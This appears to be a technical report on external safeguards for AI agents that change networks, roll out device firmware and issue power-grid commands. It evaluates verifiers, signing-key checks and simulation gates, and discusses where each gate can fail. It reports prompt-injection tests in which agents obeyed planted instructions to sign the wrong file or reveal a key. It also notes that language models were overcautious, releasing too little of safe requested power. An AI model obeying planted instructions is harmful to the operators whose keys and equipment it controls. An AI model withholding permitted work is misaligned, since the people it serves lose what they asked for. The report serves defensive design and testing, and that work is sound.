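The best argument for unattended deployment is that a human reviewer adds little to a good verifier. A reviewer who sees the agent's one-line change to router A has to remember the filter on B to spot the problem, whereas Batfish finds it every time if the isolation invariant is on the list of checks. Review also delays urgent repairs, and people who approve dozens of harmless changes a day will start to skim.

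Two surveys from 2026 suggest that few operators have gone this far. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the EvidenceNet paper, reports that language models mostly prepare proposals, while other systems or people keep the authority to apply them. The most advanced production example is Confucius at Meta, which has run for two years and supports more than 60 applications. Its agents carry out approved procedures, and the system validates any step that might change the network before running it.

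Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, looked for evidence that safeguards keep pace with the power agents receive. They found 13 operational systems with published evaluations, covering both networks and other IT operations. Eight only read data. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, and four of those had executed actions. None had tested the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and none had an independently assessed rollback mechanism. The survey acknowledges that companies may have better systems they haven't described publicly, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests.

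This is a serious gap, because an unattended system depends on rollback when its verifier is wrong. The two surveys show that nobody has yet published good evidence that the automated alternative to human review works from start to finish. They don't show that human review is better, and neither compares error rates with and without it.

For now, whether an agent needs human approval should depend on the type of change. An agent could reasonably open a port for a new office printer without approval if the invariants cover isolation, the comparison of forwarding tables shows only the expected difference, and the operator has tested the rollback on that model of router. Changes to routes visible to other networks, to the filters that enforce isolation, or to the operators' own access should require approval. Asadli and colleagues likewise suggest human approval for high-risk changes.

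The gate should show the reviewer the predicted effect of a change, because "The office can now reach the payment system" is much easier to judge than "10.3.0.0/16 via C". People should also review the list of invariants whenever the company adds a network segment, because a mistake in the list affects every later change the gate approves.

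## An AI agent that rolls out firmware to a device fleet

Firmware has no equivalent of tools like Batfish, which can predict where a network will send packets because routers follow published protocols. Whether a new firmware image works can depend on a device's hardware revision, battery, wireless signal and attached equipment. Companies therefore test an image by installing it on a few devices and continuing the rollout if those stay healthy. How well this works depends heavily on which devices go first and on the rule for continuing.

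In 2026, AWS published *Automating IoT firmware update orchestration with an AI agent on AWS*, a reference design in which an agent makes both decisions. It is for fleets of connected devices, such as factory sensors, and comes with sample code.

### How the agent runs a rollout

An operator uploads a firmware image and specifies which devices should receive it, such as all sensors of one type with firmware below a certain version. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, and has five tools.

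| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `get_fleet_inventory` | Lists the devices eligible for the update |
| `get_device_risk_profile` | Returns a device's criticality, hardware revision, production schedule and last update result |
| `create_deployment_wave` | Creates a job that installs the image on a chosen set of devices |
| `get_wave_health` | Counts the successes, failures and timeouts in a wave |
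| `rollback_wave` | Cancels the job and reinstalls the previous version on the devices that failed |

The agent divides the fleet into waves. The canary wave is 5% of the fleet, all low-risk devices. The next wave is a mixed 20%, and the remaining 75% follow in batches of 500. If a device is in its production hours when the agent plans a wave, the agent moves it to a later batch so a restart doesn't interrupt manufacturing. AWS IoT Jobs delivers the image and collects each device's report. A wave ends when every device has reported, or after 30 minutes by default.

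The agent then compares the results with these rules:

- If more than 98% of devices succeeded, it proceeds to the next wave.
- If 95–98% succeeded and the rest only lost their connection, it waits ten minutes and tries again. After three such pauses without improvement, it rolls back.
- If fewer than 95% succeeded, or the failures in the 95–98% band are of mixed types, it rolls back.
- If any device is in a boot loop, restarting over and over without ever starting properly, it rolls back whatever the success rate.

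A rollback stops all later waves and alerts the operator. Devices that installed the new version successfully keep it.

AWS tested the design on 100 simulated devices, using three scripted scenarios: a 99% success rate, boot loops on 8% of devices, and lost connections at one site. AWS describes what the agent should do but doesn't report how often the model followed the rules. One correct run of each scenario would be weak evidence, since an agent that broke its rules in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of getting all three right. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of an agent running firmware updates on a real fleet.

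AWS calls the design a reference implementation and recommends that, in production, a person approve the full-rollout waves. The canary wave and the 20% wave would still go ahead automatically.

### Which safeguards the model can't override

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Can the model override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wave sizes of 5%, 20% and 75% | System prompt | Yes |
| Success thresholds and the boot-loop rule | System prompt | Yes |
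| No updates during production hours | A tool works out whether the device is in production, and the model acts on the answer | Yes |
| At most 500 devices per wave | AWS doesn't say | Unknown |
| Only five tools | Agent software | No |
| Access permissions | AWS's permission system | No |
| Human approval before full rollout | Left for the customer to add | No, if the workflow waits for it |
| Signature check | Each device | No |

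AWS lists its thresholds among the guardrails, but they are only advice because they are in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. AWS presents the agent's freedom to "reason beyond" them as an advantage. For example, if all failures share a hardware revision, the agent pauses to investigate instead of rolling back the whole wave. This condition is always true when only one device has failed, so a single boot loop in the canary wave is a reason both to roll back and to pause. The agent rolls back in AWS's walk-through, but a different run could end differently. A pause would do little harm, since no more devices would receive the image, but continuing the rollout would be serious, and nothing outside the model prevents it.

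The permissions also have a gap, because the agent's role can create jobs, which could let it install faulty firmware on every device. This is the role's most dangerous permission. The role can also inspect and cancel jobs, read the inventory and call the model, but it can't delete devices or change their certificates. AWS's permissions reference lists devices and device groups among the resources for the job-creation permission, so an administrator should be able to limit the agent's role to a canary group.

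The post is also unclear about what creates the jobs. In one part, AWS says that Step Functions, a service that runs fixed sequences of steps, creates the job for each wave. Elsewhere it says that the agent creates and manages the jobs, which matches the tool list. If only Step Functions can create jobs, it can hold back each wave until the previous one has passed, but an agent that can also create them could start the third wave before anything has checked the second.

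AWS describes **the 500-device cap** in the same paragraph as the prompt thresholds and the tool list, but doesn't say whether the prompt or the tools enforce it. According to AWS's list of quotas, the job service also has a limit of 100 targets per job, which customers can't raise. Each device is a separate target in the sample, so a batch of 500 wouldn't fit into one job unless the code splits it up. The test couldn't have revealed a problem with either limit, because the largest wave in its 100-device fleet is 75 devices. An operator who wants to rely on the cap should check the code of `create_deployment_wave` for it and add it there if it is missing.

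### Moving the thresholds into the workflow

AWS's rules don't need a language model. The `get_wave_health` tool already returns structured counts, including the number of boot loops, so ordinary code in the workflow could apply the same rules:

```
after each wave:
  counts missing or out of date           -> stop and alert the operator
  any boot loop                           -> roll back
  success rate below 95%                  -> roll back
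  success rate from 95% to 98%:
     only lost connections, and
     fewer than three pauses so far       -> wait 10 minutes, check again
     otherwise                            -> roll back
  next wave is full rollout, no approval  -> wait for a person
  otherwise                               -> create the next wave
```

The first rule isn't in AWS's design. It makes the workflow fail closed if the health data doesn't arrive.

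The workflow would hold the permission to create jobs. The agent would submit a plan for each wave, and the workflow would check the number of devices, their type and their production hours before creating the job. The agent could still request a stop at any time, for example if it noticed that all the failures came from one hardware revision. Noticing patterns that no rule covers is the most useful thing a model can add, and a mistaken stop would only delay the rollout.

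The job service can enforce some limits without new code. AWS's *AbortCriteria* explains that a customer can have the service cancel a job once a given percentage of devices fail, provided that a minimum number have been notified. In AWS's example, the service cancels if at least 20% of updates have failed after 100 are complete. With those numbers, the rule could not trigger in a five-device canary wave, which never reaches 100. The rule can count failed, rejected or timed-out updates, but it has no separate category for boot loops, so the workflow still has to check for them. The guide to these jobs from FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, explains that customers can also limit how many devices the service notifies per minute. This slows the rollout, which gives the other rules time to take effect.

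The check on production hours should also move from the agent to the job service. The agent checks the hours when it plans a wave, which leaves the same gap between check and action as a saved Terraform plan. A device that is idle at 05:50 may restart at 06:05, after the factory has started work. The job service has offered maintenance windows since 2023, and AWS (2023) says that devices are notified of a job only inside the window. The window should close early enough for the last device to finish installing before work starts. A company whose sites keep different hours could create one job per site.

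All of these rules depend on correct failure counts. A device that can't start may not be able to report anything, so the cloud system can mistake a boot loop for a lost connection. AWS doesn't explain how real devices would report a boot loop. It says the agent reads each device's "shadow", a cloud copy of the device's last reported state, but the permissions it lists for the agent don't include reading shadows. If nine devices in a batch of 500 are in boot loops and the system records them as lost connections, the success rate is 98.2%, and the code above would release the next batch.

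### What a clean canary wave proves

In AWS's boot-loop scenario, the firmware breaks 8% of devices. If devices fail independently, there is about a 66% chance (0.92⁵) that all five canary devices stay healthy and the agent proceeds with the rollout. AWS's walk-through demonstrates the rollback by showing one of the five devices failing, which is less likely than none failing.

The second wave adds 20 devices. The chance that the first 25 devices all stay healthy is 0.92²⁵, or about 12%. In that case the remaining 75 devices get the image, and about six of them break.

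To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the operator needs *n* devices, where 0.92ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.92 gives 35.9, so the operator needs 36 devices. The operator would need many more to have the same chance of seeing a rarer fault.

| Share of devices affected | Chance that 5 devices show nothing | Chance that 25 devices show nothing | Devices needed for a 95% chance of one failure |
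|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 8% | 66% | 12% | 36 |
| 2% | 90% | 60% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 299 |

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in this calculation. A canary wave of 5% is 250 devices in a fleet of 5,000, which is enough to catch most faults that affect more than about 1% of devices. In a fleet of 100 it is five devices, which are unlikely to catch anything but a widespread fault. The rule should therefore set a minimum number of devices as well as a percentage. In a fleet of 100, a minimum of 36 devices puts more than a third of the fleet at risk. To reduce that risk, the operator can reach 36 in several steps, such as 5, 10 and 21, and stop at the first failure. The chance of detecting the fault is the same as with a single wave of 36, but usually fewer devices break.

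Small waves also change how many failed devices each percentage threshold represents. The next table gives these numbers, leaving out boot loops, which always trigger a rollback.

| Devices in the wave | Proceed | Pause (if only connections were lost) | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 failures | Never | 1 or more |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 75 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 500 | 0–9 | 10–25 | 26 or more |

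With only five devices, the canary wave can have a success rate of 100% or 80% but nothing between, so it can never land in the 95–98% band. One device with a poor wireless signal is enough to cancel the rollout, even though AWS says lost connections may be temporary. In a batch of 500, the agent proceeds with nine failures, and it can do so in every batch because the thresholds apply to each wave separately. AWS points out that a 2% failure rate means one device in a canary group of 50 but 100 dead devices in a fleet of 5,000. At a rate just under 2%, nearly as many devices would fail without ever causing a pause, so the workflow should also keep a running total of failures for the whole rollout.

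The arithmetic so far assumes that the canary devices are a random sample of the fleet, but the agent picks low-criticality devices because a failure there does the least harm. If a fault is limited to a hardware revision used only in critical equipment, a canary wave of any size will miss it. The production-hours rule adds another bias because every device in the wave is idle when it gets the update, so a fault that appears only under load may not show. The agent also assesses each wave as soon as it completes. AWS counts this speed as a benefit, but the results would not include a slow fault, such as a memory leak that crashes a device after two days.

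A better canary wave would include the least critical device of each hardware revision and run through a full production shift before the next wave starts. The inventory already records hardware revisions, so the workflow could reject any plan that omits a revision.

### What the device checks for itself

The device is the last enforcement point and can reject an image no matter who created the job. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published two documents on how this should work. The first, *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (RFC 9019; Moran, 2021), describes a firmware manifest, signed metadata that comes with each image and states which devices may install it and under what conditions. The device checks the manifest against its own properties.

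| Question the device has to settle | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Does it trust the author? | Public keys and authorisation rules stored on the device |
| Is the image intact? | The signature |
| Is the image for this device? | Vendor, class and device identifiers |
| Is it older than the current firmware? | Sequence number |
| When should it install the image? | An instruction to wait |

The second document, RFC 9124 (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*), defines each of these fields. It defines a class as a set of device types that can all accept the same firmware, and suggests deriving the class identifier from details such as the model, hardware revision, bootloader version and silicon batch. A class can be narrower than necessary but never broader. If a company gives two incompatible hardware revisions the same class,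 each will accept firmware that only works on the other.

The sequence number protects against downgrades. It goes up with every release, and the device rejects a manifest with a lower number than the one it has. Without this check, a device would accept any older image the company once signed, including one with a security hole that a later release fixed.

Suppose a sensor of hardware revision B has installed manifest number 41. Five manifests arrive, all with valid signatures.

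| What arrives | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number 42, for revision B | Install | Every check passes |
| Number 42, but the image has a corrupted byte | Refuse | The image doesn't match the fingerprint in the manifest |
| Number 42, for revision C | Refuse | Wrong class |
| Number 38, for revision B | Refuse | Older than the current firmware |
| Number 42, for revision B, with a bug that causes a boot loop | Install | Every check passes |

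The signature proves who approved the image and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the image works. The file that crashed millions of Windows machines in 2024 came from CrowdStrike, so a signature check would have accepted it.

A valid signature also doesn't make the timing right, but the manifest can set conditions for installation. Moran and colleagues give examples such as installing only on Sunday at 02:00, first shutting down the equipment that the device controls, or asking the user to confirm. Since the signature covers these conditions, an agent can't relax them. A manifest can also expire, which stops a device from acting on an old approval, but the device needs a clock it can trust. Installation conditions and expiry are both optional. The manifest may also include a human-readable description, but the device must not base any decision on it.

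Downgrade protection can block AWS's rollback. The `rollback_wave` tool reinstalls the previous version, but a device that checks sequence numbers will refuse the old manifest. Someone with the signing key has to issue a new manifest that pairs the old image with a higher number, ideally before the rollout starts, so that a repair doesn't have to wait until the keyholders are available. This manifest should expire soon after the rollout because it permits the downgrade that the sequence number is meant to prevent.

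A device in a boot loop may not be able to receive the fix, like the Windows machines in the CrowdStrike outage. Recovery then depends on the bootloader, the small program that starts the firmware. Moran describes only two ways to recover from invalid firmware: the bootloader switches to another valid image already stored on the device, or it obtains a new one. Switching requires memory for a second image, and obtaining a new one requires a bootloader that can download and install firmware by itself. The bootloader must also recognise that the firmware is faulty, but a faulty image with a good signature looks valid. Devices can therefore treat new firmware as provisional and go back to the old image unless the new one reports that it is running properly, much as a router undoes a configuration that nobody confirms.

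### Keeping the signing key away from the agent

In Moran's architecture, the firmware author hands the image to the device operator, who decides whether and when to deploy it. The author can't start an update. A company loses this separation if one agent can prepare a release, sign it and roll it out. Under the controls above, the agent can prepare a release and roll it out, but people should sign it.

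Companies usually protect a signing key by creating it inside a hardware security module, which signs data on request but never reveals the key to the requesting software, including an agent. For important releases, a company can also require k-of-n approval, in which at least *k* of *n* keyholders must agree, such as two out of three. Firmware manifests can support this because Moran and colleagues require the format to allow several signers. Rules stored on the device being updated would then state how many signatures it needs.

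If signing a release takes two of three keyholders, one can be on holiday without blocking it, and one stolen key isn't enough to sign anything. But this rule is a weaker check on quality than it seems. If each keyholder wrongly approves a bad release one time in five, independently of the others, a bad release that needs approval from both of two keyholders gets through 4% of the time. If three keyholders all review it and any two approvals are enough, that rises to 10.4%, because there are more possible pairs who could both miss the fault. A company can avoid this increase by letting any one refusal block the release. If all three keyholders rely on the same summary written by the agent, their mistakes won't be independent, and the figure could approach the 20% of a single reviewer.

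Keyholders could also use signatures to control when each wave can install the image. A device can belong to more than one class, so a company could create an extra class for canary devices, and the keyholders could first sign a manifest that only those devices accept. After looking at the canary results, the keyholders would sign a manifest for the rest of the fleet. Until then, the other devices would refuse the image, even if the agent created jobs for all of them. Each device would thus enforce the approval that AWS recommends.

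A hardware keystore alone doesn't stop the wrong file from being signed, because it can't distinguish a request that reflects what the operator wanted from one caused by an instruction in a document the agent was reading. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, August 2026) tests what happens when an agent can ask such a keystore for signatures. Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, put several checks in front of the keystore. In the most important one, the operator registers a hash, a short fingerprint, of the exact file to be signed before the agent starts, using a tool that the agent doesn't have. If the agent later asks for a signature on anything else, the hashes differ and the software refuses. If the operator hasn't registered a hash, the request goes to a person and is refused if that person doesn't answer within the time limit.

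The test used 12 scenarios in which a document contained planted instructions. Three models ran each scenario four times with the checks and four times without, for 144 runs in each condition.

| Planted instruction | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the wrong file (key in the keystore) | 18 of 108 runs | 0 of 108 |
| Reveal the key (key in an ordinary file when there were no checks) | 8 of 36 runs | 0 of 36 |

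The first row shows that a key can be safe from theft and still be used to sign the wrong file, which happened in one run out of six. The zeros are convincing because they follow from the design. Comparing two hashes doesn't depend on the model, and an agent can't reveal a key that isn't on the computer. The checks didn't block any of the ten legitimate tasks the models attempted, though ten is a small number.

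A second language model in the design judges whether each request fits the operator's original instruction, but it was unreliable. It is given the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents. When the wrong file had a plausible name, the judge did not block it in any of 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that nothing should depend on this judge and that its only use is to reduce the number of requests people have to review. The names of firmware files often differ by only one digit in the version number, so a check based on names would be especially weak for firmware.

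Registering a hash suits firmware well, because the image exists before the rollout begins. The build system could register the hash of the image that passed its tests, and the keystore would then sign only a manifest for that image. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to 1.4 seconds per signature, depending on the hardware and whether the judge ran. That delay doesn't matter for something a company signs a few times a month. The agent's key must also be separate from any key that other software on the same machine can use, because a request made through that software would bypass the checks.

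The study has limits that matter for firmware. Sambrook and Sovio tested the signing of documents, not firmware images, and ran most of the evaluation on a software imitation of a keystore. They confirmed that the system also works with a real security chip, but didn't repeat the attack tests on it. They didn't test k-of-n approval or human judgement. In the attack runs, requests sent for approval timed out and counted as blocked, and in the legitimate runs the test software approved them automatically. The experiment therefore can't show how often a person asked for approval would have signed the wrong file.

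## Simulating a power-grid command before releasing it

Before releasing a power-grid command that an AI agent proposes, a gate can calculate the command's effect, much as Batfish does for a routing change. Grid operators can do this calculation too, because electricity follows known physical laws. They can't safely test the opening of a power line on a small part of the grid, the way a company tests firmware on a few devices. When a line opens, its power moves to other lines at once, and an overload there can spread before anyone has looked at the results.

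*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate of this kind and tests it on a simulated grid. The study is useful partly because it measures what happens when the gate's model of the grid is wrong.

### From the agent's proposal to the equipment

The agent in Rafy's design has no credentials for the grid equipment. It can only send proposals to the gate, and those proposals can only use a fixed set of four commands.

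| Command | What the agent specifies | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Change a generator's output | The generator and the new output in megawatts (MW) | Generator and line limits |
| Open a line | The line | Whether part of the network would be cut off, and line limits |
| Shed load (disconnect some demand) | The location and the fraction | Limits on total cuts and on cuts to critical customers |
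| Do nothing | Nothing | Whether the present state is within limits |

The vocabulary blocks command types that nobody planned for, but a request to open an idle line has the same format as one to open the region's busiest line.

The gate therefore simulates the command on a read-only copy of the grid's latest state. If every invariant holds in the predicted state, the gate releases the command. Otherwise the equipment does nothing, and the gate lists the invariants that would have failed and escalates to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The gate writes each decision to a hash-chained log.

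### The release rule

Rafy writes the rule as a formula:

```
G(x, a) = 1[schema(a)] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]
```

- *x* is the estimated present state of the grid, including demand, generation, equipment limits and which lines are in service.
- *a* is the action that the agent proposes.
- 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- schema(*a*) means that the action fits the closed vocabulary.
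- f̂ is the grid model, so f̂(*x*, *a*) is the state it predicts after the action. The hat marks it as an estimate.
- *S* is the set of safe states. In a safe state the network is connected, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its limits and load shedding is within its limits.

The product is 1 only if both parts are 1, and the gate releases the command only then.

For f̂, Rafy uses the DC power-flow approximation. (The grid still carries alternating current, and the name refers to the simplified equations, which resemble those for direct current.) Each bus, a point where lines, generators and customers connect, has a voltage angle θ, which describes how far its alternating voltage is ahead of or behind the others. The flow on a line from bus 1 to bus 2 is *b*(θ₁ − θ₂), where *b* is the line's susceptance, a measure of how easily it carries power. The model finds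 the angles at which every bus balances, then calculates the flow on each line:

```
p = AᵀBAθ        f = BAθ
```

Here *p* is the power fed in at each bus, *A* records which buses each line joins, *B* holds the susceptances, and *f* is the list of flows.

Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 45 MW each to a town, and the agent proposes opening one. The town still needs 90 MW, so the angle difference doubles and the remaining line carries all 90 MW. If that line is rated at 100 MW in the model and the other invariants hold, *G* is 1 and the gate releases the command.

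The approximation is fast because its equations are linear. On Rafy's small test grid, the gate took a median of 0.18 milliseconds. But the approximation treats voltage as equal everywhere and ignores losses and reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network and helps maintain voltage. A gate that uses it can't detect when a command would push a town's voltage out of range.

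### The guarantee and its three assumptions

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid out of *S*, on three assumptions:

1. Every command for the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that the invariants use.

The proof begins with assumptions 1 and 2, under which a command can reach the equipment only if the gate releases it. The gate releases a command only when *G* is 1, which means the predicted state is in *S*. By assumption 3, the real state matches the prediction, so it is in *S* too.

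| Assumption that fails | Step of the proof that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every command passes the gate | Nobody calculated *G* for the command, so nothing follows about its result | An old script has its own credentials for a circuit breaker |
| 2. Only released commands take effect | The released commands are safe, but the equipment did something else | A controller carries out a queued command that the gate had refused |
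| 3. The prediction is exact | The predicted state is in *S*, but the real one may not be | The model has the wrong rating for a line |

A company can make the first two assumptions true through ordinary engineering, and can test them by submitting commands that the gate must refuse. The third assumption is never exactly true. Even if it were, the guarantee would cover only the invariants that someone has written down.

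### A zero that is partly built in

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test network with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The network comes with no line ratings suitable for this test, so Rafy set each line's rating 35% above its normal flow, with a minimum of 25 MW. Rafy ran 1,000 trials with varying demand, each testing one proposal.

A random generator made the proposals in place of a language model. It was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time in 500 "attacked" trials, which simulated an agent misled by text it had read, and 6% of the time in 500 benign trials. Rafy then put the same proposals through four arrangements.

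| Arrangement | Unsafe commands released in the 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| No gate | 421 |
| Format check only | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| Simulation gate | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because Rafy made every unsafe proposal well formed. The text filter looked for suspicious wording in what the agent had read, so its result did not depend on the state of the grid.

The zero also follows partly from the test's design. Rafy used the same grid model, line ratings and invariants to label actions unsafe as the gate used to block them, so the gate could have failed only through a programming error. Rafy acknowledges this and presents the zero as a test that the software applies its rule correctly. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0–0.76% for the zero, which accounts for chance in the choice of trials but not for any error in the model.

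Across all 1,000 trials, the gate refused 461 proposals, all unsafe by the model's standard. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have split the network and 65 would have shed too much load. These reasons help an operator, who would otherwise learn only that the gate had refused a proposal.

### When the model differs from the grid

In a second test, Rafy kept the gate's model unchanged but judged the outcomes on a grid with different values. Either the true demand at each bus differed from the measured demand by a random amount, up to a maximum, or every true line rating was a fixed percentage below the modelled one. The figures show the share of unsafe actions that the gate released.

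| Size of the error | Demand off by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Demand errors did less harm than rating errors, which all went in the dangerous direction. Some demand values were too high and others too low, so their effects on the line flows partly cancelled out.

In the example with two parallel lines, a rating error could cause an overload if the remaining line's true rating is 80 MW but the model still lists 100 MW. The gate correctly predicts a flow of 90 MW and releases the command, which loads the line 12.5% above its true rating. An error in the demand data can also cause an overload, even if the 100 MW rating is correct. If each line was carrying 52 MW when the gate's data showed 45 MW, the remaining line would end up carrying 104 MW.

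These percentages are shares of unsafe actions, so 30.09% means that the gate released about three in ten unsafe actions, not that three in ten released commands were unsafe. The percentage also depends on which agent proposes the actions. In the rating test, the gate refused every action that broke a limit in its own model. The only unsafe actions it released were borderline ones, which were within the modelled rating but above the true one. Suppose an agent makes 100 unsafe proposals, of which 70 are blatant and 30 borderline. The gate releases 30%. If a better agent avoids 60 of the blatant mistakes, the gate releases 30 of the remaining 40, or 75%, although the same number of lines overload. An operator should therefore count unsafe releases per month as well as the percentage.

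Rafy left out trials in which the grid was already over a limit before the agent acted. At the 20% error level, this removed 46 of 1,000 trials with demand errors and 159 of 1,000 with rating errors.

The gate refused no safe action at any level of error. In the rating test, it could not have refused one, because any action that overloads a line at the modelled rating also overloads it at a lower rating. The test therefore does not measure how often a more cautious gate would refuse safe commands.

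### A line with two different limits

Operators have made this kind of mistake on a real grid. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems to let a ship pass. Half an hour later, lines across the continent began to trip. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. (UCTE was the association of grid operators in continental Europe.)

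Much of the power from the open line had moved to a line between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE. Each company had its own protection settings at its end of the line. E.ON Netz would accept up to 2,550 amperes for an hour, while RWE's maximum was 1,995, 22% less. That difference is close to the largest rating error Rafy tested. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers didn't know RWE's settings. RWE said it had supplied them, most recently in 2003, and it gave them again by telephone that evening.

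E.ON Netz's staff had also judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would be secure with the first line open. They had to meet the N-1 criterion, under which the loss of any single line or generator must not set off a chain of failures. Later simulations showed that the loss of either of two other lines would have tripped the line to RWE immediately.

At 22:10, with that line close to its limit, the dispatchers changed the connections in a substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but the current rose by 67 amperes and the line tripped.

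A simulation would have helped with the last step, since the investigators' simulation got the direction right. But a gate with 2,550 amperes in its model could still have released the command. Rafy's gate might also have allowed the first switching operation, because the current on the line to RWE was still below RWE's warning level just afterwards, and Rafy's invariants don't include N-1. For the same reason, the gate might allow one of the town's two lines to be taken out of service if the other can carry 90 MW, even though the town would lose its supply if that remaining line failed.

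### What more safety costs

One remedy is a safety margin. With a 20% margin, the gate in the two-line example would treat the 100 MW rating as 80 MW and block the command. The same margin would have prevented every unsafe release in Rafy's test where the true ratings were 20% below the gate's, because it would have lowered the gate's limits to the true ones. But nobody knows in advance how wrong the records are. If the line can carry 100 MW, the margin blocks a safe command and delays maintenance.

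*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured this drawback on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Owners ask to feed in more power, which raises the voltage nearby, and the gate has to keep the voltage within 5% of its normal value. The gate uses an AC model, which includes voltage and reactive power, and also rejects visibly inconsistent data. When the records were correct, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones.

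An AC model needs more data than a DC model, such as the settings of voltage regulators and solar inverters, and any of it can be wrong. Xia put one error at a time into the records and compared three versions of the gate.

| | AC model alone | With a 0.5% margin | With separate meter readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe requests approved when:** | | | |
| a solar unit is recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
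| a line's impedance is 60% above the record | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| an inverter's voltage control is off but recorded as on | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| a regulator's setting is recorded one step too low | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| **Safe requests refused when the records are correct** | 3% | 51% | 22% |

(A local grid has three phases, or sets of wires, and a house or small solar unit usually connects to only one.)

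A margin of 1% stopped all the unsafe requests in these four rows but also refused every safe one, because Xia chose only safe requests that would bring the voltage within 1% of the limit. Margins would refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests, which keep the voltage further from the limit.

The last column shows a way to check the model against the grid. At up to four places near the solar units, the gate reads the voltage from a customer's electricity meter, adds the rise that the model predicts and compares the total with the limit. It therefore relies on the model only for the change in voltage. If the total is within the limit, the gate releases a quarter or half of the requested increase and checks that the voltage moves as predicted before it allows the rest.

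Against these accidental errors, the 0.5% margin stopped about as many unsafe requests as the separate readings did, or more, but it refused more than twice as many safe ones. The separate readings had a far greater advantage when someone had falsified the data the gate normally uses. They worked least well for solar units recorded on the wrong phase, because the list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same faulty records.

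**Fresh measurements** help with demand errors, and Rafy recommends that the gate check the age of its data. However, a gate that refuses to act on old readings will refuse every command when a communications link fails. According to Xia, reading a meter on demand takes minutes, which is acceptable for a solar owner's request but too slow for an emergency. Fresh readings also don't fix a wrong line rating, which has to be corrected in the records.

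**Dynamic models** simulate the seconds after a change, when voltages and frequency swing before they settle. Neither gate uses one, so Rafy's gate could approve a command whose final state is safe even if the swings beforehand would trip a generator. A dynamic model would take longer to run and would need data on how each generator responds, which can be wrong too.

### How real language models behaved

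Xia also replaced the random proposals with ones from language models, which Rafy leaves for future work. Three Claude models handled requests using tools that gave them the grid estimate, the grid model's predictions and the separate meter readings. When a solar unit was recorded on the wrong phase, a simple script that trusted the estimate caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe requests. Without a gate, Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, caused four violations, Sonnet 5.5 caused one and Opus 5.5 caused none. The models did better than the script because they usually chose to compare the estimate with the meter readings.

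The models were also overcautious. When the records were right and the request was safe, they released only 68–76% of the power requested, compared with 96% for the script behind Xia's gate.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could use the gate as a tool. When the gate was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. In 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations with the optional gate and 12 with the compulsory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, differences small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the gate had approved, so the way to reduce them was to improve the gate's evidence.

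These agents had good tools and a narrow task, so the results may not carry over to a busy control room. But they suggest that Rafy's generator, which picks mostly from the most severe errors available, poorly represents the mistakes a capable agent would make. More of the testing should cover borderline cases.

### One command at a time

Rafy's gate checks one action against one snapshot of the grid. Suppose three identical lines each carry 30 MW and have a limit of 50 MW. Opening any one of them leaves 45 MW on each of the other two, which is safe. Now suppose the agent proposes opening two of them, one second apart. If the gate checks both proposals against the same snapshot, it releases both commands, and the third line must carry 90 MW. The gate can avoid this by holding the second command until new measurements show the effect of the first. Where a control centre polls its devices once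 a minute, an agent could then make only about one change a minute.

A gate can also release a command that is safe now but leads to trouble later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. At 94 litres, a check that looks one second ahead predicts at most 96 and allows the valve to open. The tank may then reach 100 litres three seconds after the valve opens, because the valve cannot close sooner.

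Alshiekh and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They add a shield, a separate program that either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Before the learner starts, software treats control as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that lead to those states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

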